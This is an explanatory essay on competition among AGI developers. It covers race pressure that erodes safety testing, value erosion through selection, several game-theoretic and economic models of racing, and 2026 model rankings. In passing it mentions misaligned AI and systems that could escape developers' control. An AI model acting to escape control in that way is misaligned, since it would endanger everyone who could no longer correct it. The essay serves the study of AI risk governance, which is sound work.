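# Arms races and value erosion among competing AGI developers

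## The two claims and the background they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no generally agreed test for it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, leaves the definition to each contributor. Most describe a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. An AGI developer is a company or state whose project could plausibly build such a system. Several exist in late 2026, and their rivalry has led to two claims that people often treat as one.

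One claim is that, while AGI is being developed, race pressure pushes every developer into risks that none would take alone, such as cutting short the tests that show whether a powerful system does what its operators intend. Race pressure is the incentive a developer has to move faster or take more risk when it fears a rival will reach AGI first.

The other claim is about how competition affects human values, both before AGI arrives and long afterwards. Value erosion is the loss of things people care about because those who give them up compete better. Privacy, leisure and a say in how one is governed could all be lost this way.

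Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose two companies skip months of testing, one of them reaches AGI, and by luck the system works as intended. The winner then uses it to prevent any serious competitor from arising. The race was reckless, but competition has stopped, so it can no longer cause value erosion. Now suppose there is no race because a treaty gives every developer all the time it wants, and AGI arrives without mishap. Firms hand their management to AGI systems, and those that keep slower human directors lose customers to those that don't. After some decades of this competition, people own little and decide even less.

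Dafoe (2018) distinguished racing from value erosion in much this way in *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford. He described racing as making a disaster with misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) much more likely. He listed value erosion separately, as a danger that would remain even if the world escaped war, totalitarianism and misaligned AI.

### Where the worry came from

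Dafoe built on older work. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that unchecked competition might favour forms of life lacking much of what makes life worth living. The economist Robin Hanson described one such world in *The Age of Em* (2016), where machine agents displace biological humans from the economy and live near subsistence themselves, though Hanson dwells less on the loss than other writers. In 2013 Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman modelled racing teams that trade safety for speed. Dafoe's agenda brought both topics into one field of study, and in 2020 he stated what they have in common: intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that reduces competitive performance, just as they might sacrifice safety.

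Neither claim requires anyone to be malicious or incompetent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this kind of danger structural because the harm arises from the situation actors are in. They contrast it with misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and with accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Their best example is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Some of that pressure came from inside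 the company, so the case is only partly about rivalry. It still illustrates that in many situations a more careful person in the same position would leave the risk about the same.

### Two games

Game theory can model such situations as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and only their order matters.

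**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice, and mutual racing is the only one here. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

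The stag hunt differs only in that each side prefers restraint if the other also shows restraint. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can leave the hunt and catch a hare alone.

**Stag hunt**

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 4 to 2, but the game now has two Nash equilibria, one where both players restrain themselves and one where both race. Trust determines which one they reach. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one half.

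The danger of AGI itself might turn the 4 into a 2. Suppose victory is worth 4, disaster is worth 0, and a developer who races alone has some chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is 25 per cent, racing alone is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint. Above 25 per cent, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt (holding the other payoffs fixed, which is a simplification). Much of the argument about racing is about the probability of disaster and whether the people in charge believe it.

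*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Inspections that reassure each side may be enough to sustain an agreement in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement has to change the payoffs, for example through penalties. *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that any realistic commitment could do so once a state thinks its survival is at stake.

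### Costs to others, time and growth

The two tables leave out everyone except A and B. An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it, and AGI could cause very large ones. Suppose a shortcut adds one percentage point to a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 100, and one point to the chance of a disaster in which the developer would lose 10 and the world 1,000. The developer expects to gain 1 and lose 0.1, so it takes the shortcut, while the world's expected loss is 10. Even if a race harms no outsiders, the competitors impose externalities on each other, because whatever raises one's chance of winning lowers another's. Each therefore spends more on winning than the group would choose.

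The total risk of disaster depends on the length of exposure and the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Racing might raise the hazard rate but shorten the exposure. A 1 per cent yearly hazard over twenty years and a 4 per cent yearly hazard over five both give a total risk of a little over 18 per cent. Two contributors to the RAND collection disagree about where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge one another, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger, since fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps is in effect worried about the length of exposure and Brundage about the hazard rate, and settling their disagreement requires an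 estimate of both.

Those who side with Brundage often favour pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, so at least some of the people who decide how fast to develop AI believe they are under this pressure.

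Value erosion can happen without anyone choosing it, through selection, the process by which variants that grow or spread faster make up more of the total. For example, two groups of firms might start at equal size. One grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other grows by 4 per cent because it keeps some costly commitment, such as one to human staff. After a century the first group makes up 72 per cent of the total, and after five centuries over 99 per cent, even if no firm ever abandons its commitment.

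Three further ideas bear on whether such a process would run to its end:

- A **single dominant actor** is one decision-maker strong enough to prevent serious competition. Some of the literature calls it a singleton. It could halt selection, for good or ill.
- **Strategy-stealing** is the idea that actors with any values can copy the best competitive strategy and so keep their share of resources. The slower firms in the example would grow at 5 per cent now and spend the proceeds on what they care about later.
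- **Lock-in** means that an arrangement or set of values becomes so entrenched that it lasts indefinitely.

A single dominant actor might end value erosion, but developers who hope to become that actor, or fear that a rival will, have a strong reason to race.

### Arms race, innovation race or market

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to one another, with no fixed finish. In an innovation race, they compete to reach one invention first, and the winner gets a large reward. Ordinary market competition has no finish and no single prize, so the firm with the second-best product can still sell it. These differences matter for safety because a careless firm in an ordinary market can lose the customers its product harms, while a developer in a winner-take-all race might lose everything by spending a week on caution.

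Much of AI development looks like a market. Anthropic priced its Claude Fable 5.2 model at $8 per million input tokens (small chunks of text), down from $10 for the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The company in second place also earns a lot. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, by the technology commentator Parekh (2026), puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at roughly $70 billion.

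The case for calling AGI development an innovation race is that a short lead might become permanent if AGI could automate AI research or give a state a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. AGI doesn't clearly meet this requirement, since developers could disagree about whether anyone had reached it. Dafoe's definition avoids this problem because it defines a technology race by large gains from relative advantage, which can exist whether or not there is a finish line.

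AI competition most resembles an arms race where AI has military uses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and the company restricts it to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A state that sees a rival acquire such tools has reason to keep seeking better ones.

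Even so, several scholars think the military label is misleading. Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge, stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses across the economy. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. PEASEC, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, describes a middle ground in its summary of their underlying research, in which countries pursue a mix of economic interests, security and status, and rarely use the chances they have to cooperate. The mixed label seems the most accurate of the three. It also means that evidence from weapons programmes or patent races will apply only partly to AGI.

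### The developers in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all American, are at or near the top of the main public rankings. Moonshot AI and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers. All six are companies. The debate over racing involves states mostly by asking whether they should push their national industries ahead.

The leaders are very close together. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) lists scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 59, and the best openly downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65. That lead depended on running the model at its most expensive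 setting. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the top models tied at 62 one step down.

Other measures put other companies first. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Parekh puts Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models level at about 174. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra had topped the index at 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's best model. OpenAI's gain from one model to the next was thus several times the gap between the companies. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Users who vote blind between answers on the Arena website prefer Google's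 model. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's best model at 1527 points, Meta's at 1511 and Anthropic's at 1506, with no OpenAI model in the top ten. On Arena's Elo scale, Google's 21-point lead over Anthropic means that voters would pick Google's model about 53 times in 100.

None of this shows that any developer is about to build AGI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices, in which none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

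The rankings also cover only released models. Parekh notes that on OpenAI's internal measure of error in predicting text, an unreleased model scores about 0.73 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 0.76 (lower is better). Each company computes this measure on its own data, so scores can't be compared across companies. A developer can see how close its rivals' public models are to its own, but it has to guess how good their unreleased models are.

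## How a race to be first can reduce safety

A developer has to decide how cautious it can be without falling behind, even when it can only guess how good its rivals' unreleased systems are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this decision, which later papers have reused, extended and disputed. The model shows which features of a race raise the danger, but it doesn't estimate how dangerous any real race is. Unexpectedly, teams in the model take more risk when they know more about who is ahead.

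Suppose *n* teams compete to build the first AGI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score finishes first, which ends the race. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

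A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if anyone's system causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals, from 0 to 1. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while for a team with *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that extra point offsets only a tenth of the possible range in capability. If µ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps them.

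### Why each team cuts its precautions

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This was a fair description of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew how much money and staff they had, but nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

Since the teams all have the same information, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε, which changes the result only if its best rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/µ, however many teams there are. When it happens, the team gets a win of its own, worth *s*, instead of a rival's win, worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The difference is *se*, so the expected gain from lowering safety is ε*se*/µ.

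The shortcut also has a cost. In the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now wins with a system that is ε more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is therefore ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*)

as long as µ is smaller than *en*. If µ is equal to *en* or larger, every team chooses complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

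With *e* = µ = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 0.5, while five teams choose *s* = 0.2 and the risk is 0.8. Each team is less careful when it has more rivals, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning bears the consequences of its own carelessness less often than a team with an even chance. The extra rivals do not make a shortcut any more likely to change the result.

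No team gains by giving up safety, because they all cut it by the same amount and the most capable team still wins. In the two-team example, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. As in the prisoner's dilemma, individual incentives leave every team worse off, but here the size of the loss depends on µ, *e* and *n*, each of which suggests a remedy.

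Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done about µ, since it depends mostly on the technology, although funders could favour lines of research where recklessness gains little. Reducing enmity (*e*) looks more promising. Joint projects and shared discoveries would lower it, and a contract might too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to one such contract, in which AI companies promise in advance to share out part of any enormous profits. Companies have less reason to fear losing if they would get some of the winner's gains. The paper also points out that *e* may already be well below 1 for firms, either because coming first is not a very large advantage or because a disaster would damage the wider economy they depend on.

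### What changes when teams know where they stand

Now let each team know its own capability but nobody else's. A strong team will probably win anyway, so a shortcut gains it little and costs it a lot. A weak team is in the opposite position. Call a team's capability *x* and let *s*′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain from a shortcut equal to its cost gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), and the solution is a straight line:

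*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

The most capable team still wins, so the overall risk is the average of 1 − *s* over the likely capabilities of the best of *n* teams. With *K* = *en* − *e* + 1, this risk is *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ is at least *K*, and 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ is smaller.

If every team's capability is public, all that matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake it by dropping to just below *s* − Δ, and would then have a successful project with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to attack. A leader with a long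 lead can be perfectly safe, and one with a rival close behind cuts nearly everything. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is

1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ)

if µ is at least *e*. If µ is smaller, the last term drops out.

Here is what these formulas give for two teams.

| Risk of disaster, two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
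| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In both rows, and throughout the model, the outcome is safest when teams don't know their positions in the race. A team without this information has to choose a level of safety suited to an average position. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a specific reason to take risks.

Which of the last two columns is higher depends on enmity. In the second row, a leader with public information needs a lead of only 0.5 to be completely safe, because the runner-up doesn't mind losing very much. With private information *K* is 1.5, so even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only *s* = 0.67. When skill matters a great deal, public information is much riskier. At *e* = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 10 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent with private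 information. A privately informed winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which rarely happens when µ is large. With public information, a small lead is enough to make the winner reckless, and two strong teams can easily be close in capability.

The result gives only limited grounds for objecting to public leaderboards that rank AI models to within a point or two, though taken literally it counts against them. Developers in 2026 know their own capabilities and have partial knowledge of their rivals', so the model's safest case, in which they don't know even their own, is no longer available. The model also leaves out an effect of secrecy that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, which is that it hinders the trust that agreements need. If rivals can observe and respond to one another over time, knowing more may even help them hold back.

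### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

In the 2013 model, a team can choose its level of safety, but in a company, researchers and computing time spent on testing a model can't also go into building the next one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this tradeoff. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival.

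Their first result agrees with the older one. If a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. The reasoning is similar to that behind the 1/*n* in the earlier model. A firm with a tenth of the industry's resources will probably not be the one whose safety work matters, but its speed always adds to its own chance of winning.

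The second result is that, beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if AGI is built. In an invented example of how this can happen, the winner gets 100 if all goes well and the losers get nothing, while every firm loses 100 in a disaster. The risk of disaster is fixed at 30 per cent, and each firm has the same chance of winning.

With two firms, each expects to gain 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 from the prize and to lose 30 from a possible disaster, for a net gain of 5. With four firms, each expects to gain only 17.5 from the prize but still to lose 30, because a disaster hits every firm in full however many there are. Each therefore expects a net loss of 12.5 and would rather that nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits while the other three carry on gives up its share of the prize and still faces the risk of disaster, so it expects to lose 30. Quitting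 would leave it better off only if it cut that risk from 30 per cent to below 12.5 per cent.

Dziuda gives the same explanation in UChicago Harris (2026), an account of the research from the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She says that firms keep going "because other firms are racing", and that a catastrophe would reach them whether or not they took part. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may support regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to give up safety. This would explain why some executives ask governments for help in slowing down while their companies spend billions on going faster. However, one anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thinks race dynamics lead large AI providers to lobby for deregulation, or to set the standards themselves.

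The critical size also determines how extra resources affect safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the chance of disaster in races below the critical size and raise it in races above. A likely reason is that a firm that spends more on safety trades a quick win for a longer stay in the race. In the two-firm example, a place in the race is worth 5, and faster progress by all firms brings that gain sooner. Staying in becomes more attractive, so each firm can devote a larger share of its resources to safety. In the four-firm example, a place in the race is worth minus 12.5, and faster progress brings that loss sooner. A firm's only good outcome is to win before another firm does, so it puts more into speed.

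If this is right, limits on computing power are a less dependable remedy than they seem. They would slow AGI development in any market. In a market with many firms, they would also make AGI's arrival safer, but in a market with few, they could take away the spare resources that firms use for safety work. Dziuda suggests combining a policy that limits the number of competitors with one that supports those that remain.

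Mergers directly reduce the number of competing teams, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues also thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to influence how many compete. Merging everyone into a single project would end the race, but it would also concentrate great power in whoever ran the project, and neither model accounts for that drawback.

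A commitment by one firm can also help. In the model, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer path, the others do best to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a firm whose rivals have slowed down is well placed to break its promise and win.

A cautious public project might work in a similar way, even though the people recommending it think extra competitors are dangerous. A government project designed to put safety ahead of speed offers a safer route to AGI if it wins, and UChicago Harris reports that its presence would encourage private firms to be more careful. Both benefits depend on the project staying cautious, because it would intensify the race if political leaders told it to beat a foreign rival.

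### Whether more competitors always make things worse

A year earlier, one of the same three economists, Polborn (2025), had reached the opposite conclusion about how the number of rivals affects safety. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* found that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful.

In his model, *N* players each decide how loosely to restrict a technology. The technology causes a catastrophe beyond some threshold, but nobody knows where that threshold is. If any player crosses it, all of them lose 1. Otherwise they compete for a prize, and looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger. A player with strength *x* wins with probability *x*^α divided by the sum of *x*^α over all players. The exponent α measures how decisive a lead is. A player whose technology is 10 per cent stronger than its only rival's wins 57 per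 cent of the time if α = 3 and about 95 per cent of the time if α = 30.

Only the loosest player affects the danger. Anyone stricter than that is giving up a chance of winning and making nobody safer, so in equilibrium they all come down to the same level. Let π be the value of the prize to the player who wants it most, measured against survival. If the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is

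1 / (1 + [*N*²/(*N* − 1)] × [(1 + π/*N*)/(απ)])

provided that dropping all restrictions would be riskier still. Take π = 0.1, so that even the keenest player values victory at a tenth of survival, and α = 30. With two players the risk of catastrophe is 42 per cent. With five it is 32 per cent and with ten it is 21 per cent. A less decisive contest is far safer. At α = 3 the risk is about 7 per cent with two players and 4 per cent with five.

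The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness is dangerous. In the 2013 model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a team suffers from its own shortcut only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals are added. In Polborn's model, a reckless player endangers itself whether or not it wins, and that danger is as great with ten players as with two. Adding rivals reduces the benefit of the shortcut, however, because a slight edge is less likely to decide a contest among ten. Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth if a company in third place could lose control of a system powerful enough to harm everyone, while the 2013 model's assumption is closer if only the first AGI will have that much power.

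Another reason not to take comfort from a crowded field is that Polborn's result assumes the highest value any player places on winning stays fixed as the number of players grows. The player with that valuation alone determines how reckless everyone is, and in practice each newcomer might value winning more than any existing player. If one of the five players values victory at 0.3 of survival instead of 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 58 per cent, which is higher than for the original pair. The result also requires that nobody values the prize more than survival. Polborn regards this as a mild condition, since a player at the limit would accept a coin toss between the prize and catastrophe. Company directors would presumably refuse that bet, but a government might accept it if it believed that defeat meant the end of the state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)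 suggests that officials in that position could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

In the earlier model, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams are the reckless ones and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. At *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72 when µ = 1, but lowers it from 0.03 to about 0.01 when µ = 5. With public information, adding teams does not lower the risk, because more teams mean a closer runner-up. At *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk rises from 0.42 with two teams to 0.67 with five.

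Going from one developer to two is dangerous in both models, but the effect of adding more is unresolved. Reducing six leading companies to three would still leave a race, and the case for doing so depends on assumptions about the technology that nobody can yet check.

### When second place is worth having

In both the 2013 model and the one built on budgets, the winner gets a very large reward. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the advantages of winning may be overestimated, and the revenues of the second-placed AI company so far are some evidence for that view. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study how much of the race to the bottom remains if the first firm to release a system gets a larger share of the market but the second still gets some of it.

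Their model has two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its system immediately or spend the first period beta testing it, which gives an imperfect signal of whether the system is safe. An unsafe system does great harm to society, and the firm pays for only part of it. If a system turns out to be unsafe after release, the firm can withdraw it. The two systems are similar, so if one is unsafe, the other probably is too. The economists compare the firms' choices with the choices that would maximise their combined profits.

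Competition can cause a race to the bottom even when an early release loses money on average and testing is perfect, so that releasing early teaches nobody anything. Two firms acting together would both wait, but competing firms may both release immediately because each wants the larger share of the market. Being first is worth most when both systems turn out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival to stay ahead of. The more alike the systems are, the more likely it is that both are safe, and the stronger the temptation to release early. In some cases there are two equilibria, and a firm releases early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

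But competition can also make firms too slow. If the two systems are nearly identical and testing is poor, each firm would like the other to release first and find out whether the technology is safe. Sometimes neither releases early, even though their combined profits would be highest if both did. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from racing to waiting for each other, and eventually the risk is so high that neither would release early under any arrangement.

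Competition does not always hurry firms along, because a firm can sometimes wait and learn from a rival's mistakes. But this depends on being able to withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. A developer can withdraw a faulty medical chatbot, but might be unable to withdraw a system that has escaped its control. No firm could learn from a rival's mistake if the mistake destroyed them both.

In the same model, liability aligns the firms' joint interests with society's if a firm's share of the harm equals its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus its customers' gain. If customers gain two dollars for every dollar of profit, for example, the firm should be liable for a third of the harm. Even then, the firms may release too early because they are still competing, and liability corrects only what they would choose if they acted together.

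### Does safety really cost speed?

Every model discussed so far includes a trade-off between safety and getting ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building safe AGI. It adds that a race would divert time and resources from safety research and leave the world less time to work out how to align AGI.

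The trade-off is not inevitable, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can make sensible people choose badly as a group, but denies that it must. Liability, coordination and the advantages of a reliable product can all change the outcome. A chatbot that ignores instructions or invents facts is both unsafe and hard to sell. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also helped turn the models into products that ordinary people wanted to use, so a company that neglected it would have fallen behind.

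This reply is easy to add to the 2013 model. Suppose customers want safety up to 0.6 anyway, so that only precautions beyond that level slow a team down. With no information and *e* = µ = 1, five teams would then stop at *s* = 0.6 instead of falling to 0.2, because going lower gains them no speed. This halves the risk of disaster, from 0.8 to 0.4. But competition still removes every precaution above 0.6, and if those are the ones that prevent a catastrophe, the teams are about as badly off as before.

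The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the safety that matters is visible to customers. A buyer can tell within a week whether a model follows instructions, but not whether its developer spent an extra two months looking for rare behaviour that might appear only in a much more powerful system. A developer that skips this work has a better model on sale during those two months. The emergency brake that Uber's engineers switched off was also a precaution that customers could not see.

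Companies have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thinks developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, because the public and regulators would turn against them. Even a selfish firm therefore has a motive to be careful, and perhaps to watch its competitors, since a backlash would be unlikely to affect only the company responsible. The survey also includes a suggestion that developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police each other.

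*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the fear of an accident is probably not enough by itself to make developers careful. For many firms, falling behind is the most obvious threat to survival, while a catastrophic claim for damages is rare and uncertain. The paper proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers. An insurer doesn't have to choose between spending on safety and spending on the next model, so it can insist on minimum precautions that its clients would be tempted to skip. In the example above, this would raise the 0.6.

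On balance, the doubters have the stronger argument about catastrophes. Commercial pressure quickly rewards safety that shows up in daily use, but it gives little reward for preventing an event that has never happened. Economists now mostly take the trade-off between speed and safety for granted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and concentrates on measuring the separate forces that make firms race, including the harm each firm does to the others by adding to a common danger. A race in which full precautions delayed a developer by a week would be much safer than one in which they delayed it by a year, and the models can't show which is closer to the truth.

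Armstrong and colleagues also simplify the timing. They describe a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, but they calculate only the equilibrium where it ends. Real developers choose again with every model they train, and may change course if a rival slows down or one of their own systems frightens them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a full pause to a flat-out race, and under some conditions both pause.

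## Whether a shared danger makes rivals slow down

If a disaster would ruin every competitor, each seems to have a reason to slow down. Economists who have modelled this disagree about how strong that reason is, largely because they assume different things about what a rival does while a cautious developer waits.

### A danger that drops out of the decision

The most pessimistic answer comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals each choose when to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first (the leader) pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system works, and the leader gets its value *V*, apart from a share *S* that goes to the follower. With probability 1 − π the system causes a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. The expected payoffs are

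leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. A rival deploys as soon as leading pays better than following. When we set the two payoffs equal to find that point, the loss cancels, which leaves

*V* = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π)

The size of the catastrophe, *D*, does not affect when someone deploys, but it does affect when deployment is worthwhile in itself, meaning that the leader's payoff is above zero. That requires *V* to be at least (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between the value of *V* at which someone deploys and this higher value the "suicide region", because there each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

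With the hypothetical values *I* = 10, π = 0.8, *S* = 0 and *D* = 200, the rivals deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although deployment isn't worthwhile until AGI is worth 62.5. If AGI is worth 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each would rather lead. Doubling *D* to 400 raises the threshold for worthwhile deployment to 112.5, but the rivals still deploy at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the suicide region.

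All of this depends on the follower's payoff. Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys at that same moment with a system just as likely to fail. Waiting then can't reduce the danger, so the danger gives neither side a reason to wait. Tan compares this to nuclear deterrence, but in a nuclear standoff, a side that doesn't strike first survives, so waiting is worth about zero. With the numbers above, that would raise the threshold for acting from 12.5 to 62.5 and eliminate the suicide region.

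Waiting could also help in a race to AGI, because it may give the rival more time for safety research. The model leaves out this benefit, even though π rises with the time spent on such research. If waiting does make disaster less likely, a large enough disaster will deter a side from leading. Suppose A's restraint lets B take longer, so that B's system has a 90 per cent chance of working instead of 80. With *V* = 40 and *D* = 200, A expects to lose 20 by waiting and 18 by leading, so it still leads. With *D* = 400, it expects to lose 40 by waiting and 58 by leading, so it waits.

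Beliefs about who is more careful can instead make rivals speed up. If A thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of working and B's only 70 per cent, A gains by going first merely because B would do it worse. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium, and it equals *D* times the difference between the two probabilities. If *D* is 200, the premium is 20, twice the cost of deployment, so A would deploy even a worthless system to stop B from going first. If every developer thinks itself the safest, those that most fear a catastrophe will hurry the most.

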